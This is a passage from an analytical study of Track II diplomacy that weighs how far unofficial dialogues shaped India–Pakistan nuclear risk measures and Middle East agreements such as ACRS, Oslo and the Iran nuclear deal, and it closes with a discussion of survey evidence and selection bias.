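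A dialogue can help put a sympathetic person in office, but it cannot protect them there. One of the group's Pakistani members, the retired general Mahmud Ali Durrani, became ambassador to Washington and then, in 2008, national security adviser. This is the route into policy that Kaye recommends organisers plan for. After gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai that November, Durrani publicly confirmed that the captured attacker was Pakistani, as India had been saying for weeks. Pakistan's prime minister dismissed him.

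The bus across the Line of Control got further. Kaye includes it among the ideas that unofficial groups had discussed before governments acted. India's foreign minister proposed a service between Srinagar and Muzaffarabad in October 2003. The two sides postponed their talks on it early in the peace process, according to *India and Pakistan*, a journal issue published at the time by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. The first buses ran in April 2005, and the service continued, with interruptions, until 2019. The bus is weak evidence that unofficial groups influenced governments, because the two towns lay on the old main road into the Kashmir valley and anyone wanting to reconnect the region would have thought of it.

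Indian and Pakistani patrols regularly arrest fishermen from the other country for crossing a sea boundary that the two governments have never settled. Kaye reports that almost 600 fishermen were freed after an unofficial naval meeting in 2001, and that the meeting grew out of *Maritime Cooperation Between India and Pakistan*. The paper set out stages of cooperation, from simple steps to naval arms control. If the meeting did prompt the releases, it helped hundreds of families. But the releases may instead have been linked to that year's summit at Agra between the two countries' leaders, since both governments tend to free prisoners when they want to show goodwill.

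The governments later signed a memorandum for a communication link between their coast guards, in October 2005, on the same day as the missile agreement. Khan wrote in 2010 that the link had not stopped the daily arrests and that officials used it only after the governments had decided to send those arrested home. The governments never seriously negotiated naval arms control.

### Dialogues without an agreement to their name

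The best-known India–Pakistan dialogue is named after the fort at Neemrana, in Rajasthan, where it first met in 1991. In spring 1990, with an insurgency spreading in Kashmir, the US government feared a war between the two countries, both close to having nuclear weapons, and sent Robert Gates, then deputy national security adviser, to both capitals. According to Shah, Gates's proposals included an unofficial dialogue that could continue when official communication broke down. The US Information Service launched the first Neemrana meetings, and American foundations and German organisations later took over.

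The organisers chose retired diplomats and generals because they expected their former colleagues to listen to them. Shah doubted this, because a few people at the top made security policy in both countries and even a former foreign secretary or army chief was an outsider. Seniority could win personal favours, but rarely a hearing on policy. Participants also tended to defend the official line and present a single national view to the other side. Critics cited by Shah described this as complying with a government's wishes before it had expressed them. In terms of Kraft's dilemma, Neemrana's members gave up much of their independence and got little access in return.

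The Neemrana group did produce a joint proposal, a paper giving both governments options for settling Kashmir, but Shah could not establish whether either government had used its suggestions. He could show that both tolerated the dialogue. Meetings were postponed several times for political reasons, yet the dialogue continued through years when there were no serious official talks. A former American diplomat told Shah that this was partly because the meetings were private, which spared the governments embarrassment when relations were tense. A channel that two hostile governments choose to leave open has some value to them, but that does not show that it changed their policies.

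The Shanghai Process brought Chinese and American experts together with Indians and Pakistanis to discuss nuclear arms. Including China suited India, which, as Khan explains, resists nuclear limits that apply to India and Pakistan but not to China. India still has no missile-notice agreement with China, although China has one with Russia. India therefore receives warnings of missile tests from Pakistan but not from China, the stronger of its two nuclear rivals. Alberque and colleagues list this among the main gaps in the 2005 India-Pakistan agreement.

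Two newer dialogues filled the gap after the 2008 Mumbai attack stopped the peace process. The Ottawa Dialogue, which Peter Jones runs, brings together retired commanders, diplomats and scholars, mainly to discuss nuclear dangers. The Chaophraya Dialogue has a wider membership that includes politicians and journalists. Both have issued joint recommendations, but India and Pakistan have signed no new nuclear measure since the dialogues began.

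That fits the sceptical theory, since leaders showed little interest in a deal while experienced people kept supplying proposals. The influence theory can also explain it, since officials last held expert talks on nuclear measures in December 2012, and Track II participants had no official talks to send their ideas to. Even the earlier talks had stalled. Pakistan proposed sharing information on nuclear safety, and India replied that existing multilateral treaties already provided for it.

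### The secret official channels

Some of the most ambitious talks between India and Pakistan were official but secret, and writers sometimes mistakenly count them as Track II. The envoys worked for the leaders, carried their proposals and could report back what the other leader would accept.

During the Kargil fighting in 1999, Vajpayee and Sharif negotiated through unofficial envoys. Vajpayee chose R. K. Mishra, a journalist and former politician, and Sharif chose Niaz Naik, a retired foreign secretary who had taken part in Neemrana. Shamshad Ahmed Khan, then Pakistan's foreign secretary, says in *Trump's Boast Rekindles Kargil's Buried Secret* (Kashmir Times) that the two envoys reached an understanding on a phased withdrawal, and that a leak on the Pakistani side wrecked it. He has an interest in blaming the leak, but he was in a position to know about the draft understanding. Naik's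 role suggests that unofficial dialogues can supply governments with people who already know the other side, but it is not evidence that the terms came from Neemrana.

A longer secret channel ran between envoys of President Pervez Musharraf and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh from about 2004 to 2007. They worked on a settlement that would leave the Line of Control in place but let Kashmiris cross it freely, with more self-government and fewer troops on both sides. Musharraf lost his grip on power in 2007 before the leaders could announce anything, and the Mumbai attack ended what remained of the effort.

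It is unclear how much credit Track II deserves for the bus service, the missile agreement and the 2007 agreement on nuclear accidents. The channel was open in the same years, but the leaders were then looking for things to agree on and might have reached all three without unofficial help.

### Which measures lasted

Five measures matter most for nuclear risk. This was their record by 2026:

| Measure | Agreed | Record |
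|---|---|---|
| Military hotline | After the 1971 war | Mostly useful for ending fighting, including in May 2025 |
| Exchange of nuclear-site lists | 1988 | Every January since 1992 |
| Foreign secretaries' hotline | 2004 | No known use in a crisis |
| Notice of ballistic missile tests | 2005 | Usually given, with gaps |
| Notice of nuclear accidents | 2007 | No accident so far to test it |

The exchange of lists has the best record. Under a 1988 agreement not to attack each other's nuclear sites, the two governments exchange the sites' coordinates every year, and they kept doing so through Kargil, the 2001–02 standoff, the Mumbai attacks and the 2019 airstrikes. Analysts quoted in the Stimson Center memo think the lists are incomplete and the exchange is now largely symbolic. That makes it easy to keep up. The agreement also predates all the dialogues described here, so they can't be credited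 with it.

The hotlines worked less well during crises. Khan writes that the military line was useful after Kargil but not during it, and that it also failed at the height of an airliner hijacking later in 1999. He adds that officers at times used such lines to deceive each other. After militants attacked India's parliament in December 2001, India deployed almost 800,000 troops to the border for ten months, according to an essay published by the Stimson Center (2013). American diplomacy and Pakistan's nuclear threats did more to end the crisis than any line between the two armies. When gunmen killed about 170 people in Mumbai in 2008, the foreign secretaries had a hotline, but it did not keep the peace process going.

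Missile notices have held up better, though not completely. During the 2001–02 standoff, Pakistan tested three types of missile in quick succession, which alarmed India and Western capitals. Neither country tested missiles during the crises that followed the 2008 Mumbai attacks and the 2019 airstrikes. According to the Stimson memo, it would be an overstatement to credit the 2005 agreement for this, and later events support that caution. *Stability Under Pressure* (Akhtar, 2026) notes that Pakistan test-fired a ballistic missile in spring 2025 as tension with India rose. The agreement never banned such tests, so a state can still use one as a threat if it gives three days' notice.

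Advance notice of a missile test is useful even in a tense period, because the other side does not have to guess whether the launch is an attack. In August 2019, when relations were again at a low point over Kashmir, Pakistan tested a missile with a range of 290 kilometres and said it had informed India beforehand, according to the Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Maintains Missile Tests* (2019). But notice is missing in the cases where guessing would be most dangerous. India gave none for a submarine-launched test in 2016, and the Stimson memo reports that neither side gives notice for its short-range missiles. One of these is Pakistan's Nasr, which has a range of 70 kilometres and which The Week's *A year after Operation Sindoor* (2026) calls the bedrock of Pakistan's tactical nuclear weapons. In interviews between 2022 and 2025, senior officials in both capitals complained to Alberque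 and colleagues about launches that the other side should have announced.

On 9 March 2022 India accidentally fired an unarmed BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistan before crashing. The 2005 agreement did not apply, because it excludes cruise missiles and because an accidental launch cannot be announced in advance. The hotlines were made for this kind of event, but India's foreign secretary did not call his Pakistani counterpart, and India acknowledged the launch only two days later. Some Pakistani leaders still believe that India fired the missile on purpose.

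Specialists immediately renewed their calls to add cruise missiles to the agreement, but the governments did nothing. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* argues that the accident harmed neither side enough to make a new rule seem necessary. If that is right, officials in 2022 already had a proposal but saw no reason to adopt it.

The hardest test came in 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people, most of them tourists, at Pahalgam in Indian-controlled Kashmir on 22 April. India blamed Pakistan and struck targets there on 7 May. *Military Stand-off and Quick De-Escalation*, a Pakistani account from the Institute of Policy Studies, reports that Indian missiles hit several Pakistani airbases on the night of 9–10 May, including Nur Khan, near the army's headquarters. Later on 10 May, Pakistan's director-general of military operations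 called his Indian counterpart on the military hotline, and the two agreed to stop firing. The hotline worked, but American officials had also been pressing both governments by telephone, and Washington and New Delhi still dispute how much that pressure mattered. The Indian air force also denied rumours that it had hit a suspected nuclear site, which suggests that the 1988 promise not to attack nuclear facilities still had some influence.

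Relations had not recovered by late 2026. In May, Alberque and colleagues wrote that the yearly exchange of lists continued and that the missile agreement still operated, though compliance with it was poor. The Indus Waters Treaty, brokered by the World Bank in 1960, had outlasted several wars, but India suspended its part after Pahalgam and had not resumed it. India also says it will no longer distinguish between terrorists and governments that support them. Akhtar, arguing Pakistan's case, sees this as an attempt to blame Pakistan for any escalation. In August, SouthAsia's *Trust Before Talks*, a Pakistani commentary hostile to India, mentioned growing speculation about a new back channel but thought serious talks unlikely. Any such channel would again belong to the governments.

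### What the adopted measures had in common

The measures that governments adopted differ from those they did not adopt in three main ways. First, leaders had already committed to the adopted measures. In the Lahore memorandum, India and Pakistan promised notice of missile tests, better hotlines and notice of nuclear accidents, and all three became agreements once the peace process resumed. They did not promise risk reduction centres or a settlement of Kashmir, and neither followed. This favours the sceptical theory, although leaders' promises may draw on ideas that unofficial groups had made familiar.

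The adopted measures also left each side's military options almost untouched. A country that must announce its missile tests can still build, deploy and fire the missiles. Pakistan's 1998 plan, which India would not consider, would have kept Indian offensive forces away from the border. The pipeline would have given Pakistan power over Indian energy supplies. Alberque and colleagues similarly conclude that modest, clearly defined launch-notice agreements between two states have lasted, while ambitious ones have usually failed.

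The third difference is that officials were meeting. India and Pakistan agreed on three nuclear measures in the four years after talks resumed in 2004. They have agreed on none since 2007, despite well-known gaps and the work of the Ottawa and Chaophraya groups.

Crises do not distinguish the successes from the failures, although writers on the region often stress them. Khan argues that every major treaty or measure between the two countries began in a crisis, and the Stanley Center, an American policy foundation, makes a similar point about crises and outside pressure. That may be true of existing agreements, but the crises of 2008, 2019, 2022 and 2025 produced no new nuclear measure, so a crisis is not enough by itself. The seniority of a dialogue's members does not explain much either. Neemrana had some of the most senior members, yet Shah could not find a government that had used its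 proposals.

This evidence comes from a handful of cases, and most of the successes fall in the same few years. During those years leaders wanted agreements, officials were meeting and the secret channel was open, so it is impossible to tell from the record which of these mattered most. The risk reduction centres are the most instructive exception. They were cheap, had a Cold War precedent and were proposed while officials were meeting and their leaders wanted results. But neither government adopted the proposal as its own, and careful preparation by outsiders could not make up for that.

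## Case evidence from the Middle East

Between 1991 and 2001 organisers held more than 100 unofficial events on Middle East security. The projects that ran after 1995 drew over 750 people, about 200 of them from the armed forces, including 40 of general's rank. These figures come from an essay in UNIDIR's *The Middle East* (2001) by Michael Yaffe, the State Department official who coordinated Washington's Track II programme. Yaffe had a professional interest in a large total, and the 750 includes people from outside the region, but even half as many participants would be a big programme. The US government spent about $1.5 million a year on the programme, and other Western governments about $500,000.

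Kaye judged that dialogues in South Asia had been somewhat more effective than those in the Middle East. The Middle Eastern record is still worth studying because unofficial talks ran alongside three different official efforts: a regional arms control group that collapsed, an Israeli–Palestinian accord that began as a meeting of academics, and a nuclear deal with Iran.

### Workshops beside the arms control talks

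In October 1991, after the Gulf War, the United States and the Soviet Union convened a conference in Madrid that started direct talks between Israel and its neighbours. Five working groups then took up regional problems, one of them on Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS). Fifteen regional parties, including Israel and the Palestinians, took part in ACRS, and in forty-five months they held six plenary sessions and thirty-one expert meetings. Syria and Lebanon refused to join until their own talks with Israel made progress, and the sponsors did not invite Iran, Iraq or Libya.

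ACRS was official, but it worked much like a Track II dialogue. Notte and Kane (2022), in *An Oral History of the Arms Control and Regional Security Working Group*, interviewed 40 former delegates, who described informal and voluntary meetings with no official record. The early ones were seminars on what the superpowers and the Europeans had done during the Cold War. The seminar format suited governments that did not recognise Israel, because their delegates could listen without negotiating, and the many delegations that had no arms control specialists. Some Arab delegates distrusted the European examples because the Soviet Union had joined in that kind of cooperation and then collapsed, and they feared the same for their own regimes.

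The University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation (IGCC) ran unofficial workshops during the same years. Participants heard presentations, then split into small mixed groups under the Chatham House Rule to discuss the subjects on the ACRS agenda. The chairs included Peter Jones, then at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). People and topics moved easily between the workshops and ACRS. Bruce Jentleson, a political scientist at the university, belonged to the American delegation to ACRS in 1993–94 and regularly attended the workshops.

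It is much harder to find a proposal that moved from the unofficial workshops into the official talks. After 1992 the official Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) talks took off "like a jackrabbit", in Yaffe's phrase, and left most unofficial projects behind. Few of those projects met between 1993 and 1995, because their organisers saw little they could add. ACRS delegates had already studied the obvious models, such as the American–Soviet agreement on avoiding incidents at sea, and friendly outside governments helped them with the details. Canada led the discussions on maritime measures, Turkey on military information, the Netherlands on communications and Australia on a regional security centre. Given this official help, what ACRS produced can be explained without the workshops.

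The Arms Control and Regional Security working group produced several agreements on paper. The parties agreed to notify one another of large military movements, starting at 4,000 troops and 110 tanks. They adopted guidelines for preventing incidents at sea and finished a text on search and rescue. They planned a security centre in Amman, with branches in Tunis and Doha, and in March 1995 they opened a communications network that borrowed capacity from a European one. They also agreed on a five-page declaration of principles, except for one paragraph about a zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

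### Why the official group collapsed

Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, though it neither confirms nor denies this. It has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which would oblige it to give up any it has. Israeli delegates wanted the Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) talks to start with confidence-building measures, then cover conventional forces, and take up nuclear weapons only after a general peace. Egypt's delegates accepted a gradual start but wanted serious discussion of nuclear weapons to begin at the same time.

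In November 1993 the Americans proposed getting around the problem by splitting the meetings into two "baskets", one for practical measures and one for principles and long-term goals. To reassure Egypt that the practical work would not move faster than the rest, the parties also accepted that nothing was agreed until everything was agreed. According to a Turkish delegate interviewed by Notte and Kane, this rule made the measures possible, since governments knew they would not have to carry them out before the peace talks succeeded. But it also meant that a deadlock over nuclear weapons would block the naval guidelines and the exercise notices.

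By the December 1994 plenary of the Arms Control and Regional Security (ACRS) talks in Tunis, Egyptian delegates had concluded that Israel would never seriously discuss its nuclear programme. NPT members were to decide the following spring whether to extend the treaty indefinitely, which gave Egypt a reason to press its complaint. Formal ACRS activity stopped in September 1995. Israel's peace talks with its neighbours were still going well at the time, so they do not explain the collapse.

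The two sides still disagree about who was at fault. Nabil Fahmy, an Egyptian diplomat, argued in the same UNIDIR issue that the nuclear question was only part of the problem, because Israel did not want any real arms control and meant to limit the agenda to small humanitarian steps. An Israeli delegate told Notte and Kane that Egypt "panicked" when the practical basket made progress and the other did not. In both accounts, the governments understood each other's positions fairly well by the end but could not accept them.

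Unofficial experts had foreseen this. In February 1994, *The Middle East Arms Control Agenda* (Feldman 1994) praised the progress made so far and warned that the region was heading for a "collision of timetables". Shai Feldman was a well-connected Israeli specialist and his forecast was accurate, but he did not offer a compromise that Egypt and Israel would both accept. After the ACRS talks collapsed, only unofficial groups continued the work. A series run by the University of California at Los Angeles collected more than 300 ideas for improving regional security. SIPRI's *Towards a Regional Security Regime for the Middle East* set out what participants from most ACRS countries, as well as Lebanon and Iran, thought a cooperative system would require. These joint products resembled those of Indian and Pakistani experts and were no more successful. Governments funded them and received briefings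 on them but did not resume the talks.

### A joint study and the Israel–Jordan treaty

One Jordanian participant in the unofficial talks has credited a joint study with shaping the security section of the peace treaty that Israel and Jordan signed in October 1994. If true, this would be the region's clearest case of an unofficial text influencing a treaty still in force.

The section contains ideas that were common in unofficial circles. Article 4 commits the two countries to create a Conference on Security and Co-operation in the Middle East, modelled on its European counterpart. This is a more distinctive idea than a hotline. The article also commits them to work through ACRS towards a region free of weapons of mass destruction.

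The second of these commitments has a documented official source, the agenda for talks that Israeli and Jordanian negotiators signed in September 1993, a year before the treaty. It included a pledge to work towards such a region, in nearly the same words. ACRS is another likely source. An Israeli delegate told Notte and Kane that the multilateral talks had helped the bilateral ones, and gave the treaty's paragraph on arms control as an example.

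The European-style conference is therefore the best remaining candidate for unofficial influence. Jordan's leaders had their own reasons to like the idea, since a small country gains from a forum in which its larger neighbours must follow rules, and ACRS delegates were hearing about the European experience in their seminars. The few Jordanians who knew the subject also tended to work in both official and unofficial settings. Abdullah Toukan, for example, led Jordan's ACRS delegation and later wrote a book on regional security with Feldman. In such a small circle, a participant could easily notice a real resemblance between the study and the treaty but be wrong about which had influenced the other. Comparing a dated copy of the study with successive drafts of Article 4 would do far more to settle the question than one man's recollection.

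King Hussein of Jordan had been meeting Israeli leaders in secret since the 1960s. He wanted a peace treaty, and he could safely sign one once the Palestinians had reached their own agreement with Israel. An unofficial study could have saved the negotiators some drafting. The regional conference planned in the treaty, the part that most resembles unofficial work, was never established.

### How academics came to negotiate at Oslo

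In January 1993 two Israeli academics, Yair Hirschfeld and Ron Pundak, met three Palestinians at a country house in Sarpsborg, near Oslo. Fafo, a Norwegian research institute, hosted the meeting, and the Norwegian foreign ministry paid for it. Israel's parliament had repealed its ban on contacts with the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO) only that week. Eight months later Israel and the PLO signed a Declaration of Principles on the White House lawn.

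The two delegations to the Oslo talks differed in official standing. Hirschfeld and Pundak held no office, so the Israeli government could easily have disowned them. Ahmed Qurei, who led the Palestinian group, was a senior PLO official reporting to Yasser Arafat's closest colleagues. The talks were therefore close to a Track I negotiation for the PLO from the first day, while Israel used them to find out whether the PLO would accept terms it ruled out in public.

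Yossi Beilin, Israel's deputy foreign minister, knew of the channel from the beginning and protected it, which makes him a good example of what Agha and colleagues call a mentor. His minister, Shimon Peres, informed Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin early in the year. By March the group had a draft declaration that called for Israel to leave Gaza and hand powers to the Palestinians in stages, so Rabin had a document to judge as well as a report of friendly conversations. In May he let Uri Savir, the senior civil servant in the foreign ministry, take over the Israeli side, and Oslo became a secret official negotiation. Joel Singer, a lawyer with long experience of drafting Israeli agreements, joined soon afterwards and reopened much of the text.

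This case partly supports both theories of Track II. The academics did more than carry messages, since neither leader had ordered the first meeting and the academics' draft was the basis for what followed. But both sides already had an interest in a settlement. In the UNIDIR issue, the political scientist Steven Spiegel points out that Israel had failed to suppress the Palestinian uprising that began in 1987, and that the Palestinians needed Israel because no other country could give them a state. Rabin could also have closed the channel at any time by doing nothing.

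Oslo can be roughly compared with the official talks between Israelis and Palestinians in Washington, which were getting nowhere in the same months. One was unofficial and the other official, but the more important difference was that the PLO leadership was present in Norway and formally absent from Washington, where Israel would deal only with Palestinians from outside the organisation. Track II supplied a deniable way of talking to the people who could decide, and this mattered more than the fact that the first Israelis in the room were scholars.

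The agreement put off the hardest questions, among them Jerusalem, refugees and borders, for later talks that were meant to end by 1999. Hirschfeld and Pundak began unofficial talks on these questions almost at once, meeting two Palestinian scholars in Stockholm under Beilin's protection. In October 1995 they completed an outline of a final settlement. A Jewish extremist killed Rabin days later, and Rabin's successor, Peres, did not adopt the outline. *Bridging Divides* (Allen, Badr and colleagues, 2013), a Princeton report based on interviews with 80 organisers and participants, cites the Stockholm talks as a case in which unofficial negotiators worked closely with senior officials but no formal negotiation followed. Israeli and Palestinian leaders finally discussed Jerusalem and refugees at Camp David in July 2000. The outline had existed for almost five years by then, but Spiegel judged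 the leaders' preparation "too primitive".

The secrecy that made the accord possible also weakened it. Spiegel writes that negotiators and security officials on the two sides worked well together, but few ordinary people saw this. Palestinians saw checkpoints and growing settlements, and by 2000 most told pollsters they were worse off than in 1993. Israelis lived through a wave of suicide bombings from 1994 to 1996. In 1999 Palestinian attackers killed only two Israelis, the lowest number in the country's history, thanks partly to security cooperation that the public hardly knew about. In Kaye's terms, Oslo had reached policy adjustment without filtering, which left its opponents free to explain it to the public in the years before a new uprising began in September 2000.

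### Unofficial meetings before the Iran nuclear deal

The United States and Iran had no diplomatic relations after 1980, so unofficial contact between them had less competition from official channels than in the other cases. The best-documented series of meetings began in December 2002. *The U.S.-Iran Track II Dialogue (2002–2008)*, by Randa Slim (2010), reviews it for the Rockefeller Brothers Fund, which paid for the meetings, took part in them, and had Slim as an adviser. The group met 14 times, mostly in Stockholm. The Iranians wanted the United Nations Association of the USA as an organiser because it made the talks look multilateral, and they asked the Americans to leave out Iranian-Americans.

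The participants say they supplied knowledge, a route for messages and a joint paper. American members told officials in Washington that the Iranian government was strong and would last, at a time when, by one member's account, the Bush administration thought it was close to collapse. They also say they corrected the idea that everyone in the Iranian government agreed. The Iranians reported that their notes went to senior officials, including the office of the Supreme Leader, and the Americans regularly briefed Iran's ambassador to the United Nations. An Iranian participant suggested the paper in January 2004, and by August 2005 the group had agreed on a text that proposed a framework like the 1972 communiqué between the United States and China.

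That was the month Mahmoud Ahmadinejad took office as Iran's president, and the Iranian members soon lost their access. They tried to recruit influential conservatives and failed. In September 2007 Iran's foreign minister told the organisers that his government was suspending all Track II work while it reviewed its policy. One expert told Slim that there had never been "buy-in at the highest Iranian official level". The same people and paper that had mattered to the previous government hardly mattered to the new one, as the sceptical theory predicts.

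Hassan Rouhani became president of Iran in August 2013 and made Javad Zarif his foreign minister. In November, Iran and six powers signed an interim agreement that limited Iran's nuclear work in return for some sanctions relief. Allen and colleagues credit more than ten years of Track II dialogues with ideas that laid the groundwork for this agreement. They note that Zarif had taken part in the dialogues, as had Puneet Talwar, a White House official who worked on both the public and the secret talks. They also compare the agreement's terms with three earlier publications that they label Track II outcomes, and many of the items match.

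The dates and authors weaken the comparison. Three American participants wrote the earliest publication, a magazine article from March 2008. Slim explains that they wrote it on their own initiative and that it did not result from discussion with the Iranians. Its most distinctive proposal, that Iran should make nuclear fuel only within a multinational arrangement, is missing from the interim agreement. The other two publications date from April and August 2013, after American and Iranian officials had met secretly in Oman in July 2012 and March 2013. Another match, that Iran should stop enriching uranium to 20 per cent, had been a public demand of the six powers since 2012.

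American officials explain the breakthrough differently. According to William Burns, the diplomat who led the secret talks, the opening came when the Sultan of Oman offered to act as go-between, and the move that mattered was President Obama's willingness to consider a small enrichment programme inside Iran under strict inspection. Unofficial experts had argued for something like this for years, and Talwar's experience may have made the idea easier to discuss in the White House, but Obama could also have found the argument in the press. Jones makes a stronger claim for the dialogues, that they left the negotiators familiar with each other's concerns. Without diplomatic relations, the two sides had few other ways to learn them.

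The final deal of July 2015 capped Iran's enrichment at 3.67 per cent and its stockpile at 300 kilograms. International inspectors repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the limits, but President Trump withdrew from the deal in May 2018. Allen and colleagues had seen the danger in 2013, when they urged organisers to bring in sceptics, congressional staff, and people from Saudi Arabia and eventually Israel, instead of retired diplomats who already favoured a deal. The strongest opposition to the deal came from the groups they had wanted to include.

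Iran began exceeding the limits of the 2015 nuclear deal in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60 per cent by 2021. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran, two days before American and Iranian envoys were due to meet in Oman, and the United States then bombed three nuclear sites. The UN's sanctions returned that September. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again in 2026. Abbas Araghchi was Iran's foreign minister during both wars. He had been Zarif's deputy in the negotiations of 2013–15 and knew the American position as well as any Iranian. Familiarity between negotiators had helped when both governments wanted a deal, but it did not prevent war once one of them preferred force.

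### Leaks, cancellations and danger to participants

A leak can end confidential talks, as it did in 1994 to an unofficial channel between Israelis and Syrians. Official talks between the two countries continued, and their military chiefs of staff met in Washington that December and again in June 1995. Unofficial channels lack the government backing that official talks have, so when one becomes public, a government that has tolerated it finds it easiest to let it end.

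In July 2000 an unofficial dialogue in Cairo leaked as well, and within three months the new Palestinian uprising had made such meetings much harder to defend. Arab participants withdrew and organisers cancelled events. In October the Arab League called for limits on dealings with Israelis. Yaffe wrote a few months later that Track II had so far been immune to the politics that had stopped official talks, but conceded that some Arab parties might now be less willing to attend. Track II had been immune only while the governments were on tolerable terms.

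Participants faced risks that organisers in Geneva or California did not. Gunmen shot dead two PLO officials known for their contacts with Israelis, Said Hammami in London in 1978 and Issam Sartawi in Portugal in 1983. Early in 2001 Jordan's professional associations published a blacklist of people and firms that dealt with Israel. In 2007 the Iranian authorities arrested Haleh Esfandiari, the Iranian-American director of the Middle East programme at the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, while she was visiting her mother in Tehran. They held her for more than a hundred days and accused her of using academic meetings to prepare a revolution. Allen and colleagues warn that a leak can also endanger participants' families.

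These dangers also distort the evidence. People who expect trouble at home stay away, so those who attend are unusually brave, unusually well protected or sent by their governments. They are not typical of the officials the organizers hope to influence. A participant who did carry an idea into policy may also have good reason never to mention it.

Some dialogues failed without any leak. Kaye found that a few participants went home with a worse opinion of the other side, and the same thing happened in the region's official talks. Over three years, Egyptian delegates to ACRS correctly concluded that Israel would not negotiate over its nuclear weapons, which made them less willing to continue. Allen and colleagues likewise report that Track II participants sometimes come away less confident that agreement is possible. Learning the other side's real position helps only when it is more acceptable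 than people had imagined.

### What survived to 2026

The record divides quite sharply between things people learned to say and things governments were still doing:

| Result | Where it came from | Position by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACRS communications network | Official talks | Closed in 1999 |
| Notice of large military movements | Official talks | Never carried out |
| Naval guidelines, search and rescue | Official talks | Lapsed after 1995 |
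| Regional security studies | Unofficial talks | In print, not adopted |
| Israel–Jordan peace treaty | Official talks, disputed unofficial share | In force |
| Oslo accords | Unofficial start, official finish | Palestinian self-rule survives in part, no final settlement |
| Iran nuclear deal | Official talks, some negotiators from Track II | Defunct |

The main product of the regional security dialogues was a shared vocabulary. When ACRS began, no government in the region had an office devoted to arms control, according to Yaffe. By 1995 a group of trained officials was forming and some governments had set up such offices. Later, unofficial and semi-official projects ran courses for more than fifty officials from five countries and prepared an English–Arabic dictionary of arms control terms. But Yaffe also reports that by 2001 the trained officials had virtually disappeared from most of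 the region's governments. Diplomats change posts, and they don't keep up a specialism when there are no negotiations that require it.

In 2013 diplomats from Iran, Israel and Arab states met in Switzerland for five rounds of talks about a possible conference on a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Notte and Kane write that the diplomats had no full record of ACRS because its members had agreed not to keep one. The talks failed. Landau (2012), in *The ACRS Experience and Its Relevance to the WMDFZ Conference*, had already judged conditions worse than in the 1990s. The United Nations has held a series of conferences on the zone since 2019, but Israel and the United States have not attended.

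Yaffe counts a regional seismology project, which some participants called "Seismology for Peace", among the few unofficial projects that produced practical cooperation. From 1992 the US Geological Survey and the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, working with UNESCO, brought the region's earthquake scientists together two or three times a year to exchange data and run joint experiments to calibrate their instruments. The project aimed to limit earthquake damage, but the same records help distinguish an earthquake from a nuclear test. The scientists could check each other's readings against their own, and no government had to concede anything about its weapons.

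Recent agreements in the region have owed little to unofficial dialogue, and the parties did not need it to find out what the other side would accept. Israel and the United Arab Emirates announced in August 2020 that they would establish relations, and signed a treaty a month later. Their leaders had dealt with each other for years through intelligence services and private envoys, mainly because both feared Iran. Most studies of Track II lack a comparison case in which governments wanted a deal and had their own means of preparing it. The agreement between Israel and the Emirates comes close, though it is imperfect because an Emirati research centre had hosted security workshops in the 1990s. The United States, Qatar, Egypt and Turkey mediated the Gaza ceasefire of October 2025 through official channels.

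## Surveys, experiments and comparisons of many dialogues

In a 1994 survey of South Asians who had taken part in unofficial dialogues, every respondent called the talks useful or very useful, and 77.5 per cent said the talks had built a community. Only 17.5 per cent thought the talks had influenced government policy. These percentages fit a sample of 40, in which 31 people would have said the talks had built a community and 7 that they had influenced policy. If those 40 had been a random sample of all participants, the true share who saw an influence on policy could have been anywhere from about 9 to 32 per cent.

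The people surveyed were probably not a random sample, because people who find a dialogue useless tend to stop coming. Suppose 100 people attend a first meeting and half of them find it useful. If nine in ten of the satisfied people return but only one in ten of the others, the second meeting has 45 satisfied people and 5 dissatisfied ones. By the third, about 99 per cent are satisfied, although nobody has changed their mind. Shah described something similar in the 1990s. The same people attended most of the senior dialogues, and some could boast of attending virtually every workshop in the region. Members who left a group lost prestige, which made it awkward for organisers to replace anyone. Self-selection alone could therefore have produced the survey's unanimous approval.

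The low figure for policy deserves more weight because participants have reason to believe that their meetings matter, yet most respondents did not say they had influenced a government. Some may have influenced one without knowing it.

Interview studies from the Middle East have similar limits. *Tracking for peace*, by de Vries and Maoz, explored how Israeli Jews had experienced unofficial talks with Palestinians and what had kept the talks from influencing politics. It covers only the Israeli side, and the two sides often disagree about what the talks are for. Çuhadar and Dayton asked 39 people who ran Israeli–Palestinian projects about the main causes of the conflict. Thirty-five named psychological causes such as distrust, prejudice and fear. Eight, mostly Palestinians, named the imbalance of power and the occupation. Only three, all Palestinians, mentioned power politics.

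Those answers depend heavily on who chooses to organise dialogues. People who think prejudice drives a conflict have good reason to bring enemies together, while those who blame territory and military power are more likely to work on something else. Some organisers who blamed the occupation still ran projects to reduce prejudice, and Çuhadar and Dayton suggest that donors may have found such projects easier to fund. Organisers' judgements of success are therefore a poor guide to whether a dialogue addressed what kept the two governments apart.

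### Comparing dialogues with one another

Kaye's comparison of the Middle East and South Asia draws largely on interviews. She attributes limits on a dialogue's influence to the choice of participants, domestic politics and the regional climate. The last two favoured South Asia. India and Pakistan recognised each other, usually had embassies in each other's capitals and could talk in English. In the Middle East, most of the Arab governments whose citizens attended did not recognise Israel, and a regional arrangement needed the consent of more than a dozen parties. Any of these differences could explain why ideas from the South Asian dialogues had more influence, and a comparison of two regions cannot separate their effects.

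Çuhadar and Dayton avoided that problem by studying a single conflict. They listed 79 unofficial projects between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004 and asked pioneers of the work to correct the list. They then sorted the projects by whether the participants were elites, such as academics and policymakers, or ordinary citizens.

| Period | Elites | Ordinary citizens | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
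| Before the Oslo accord | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Oslo years, to 2000 | 32 | 11 | 1 |
| After the uprising began | 10 | 14 | 1 |

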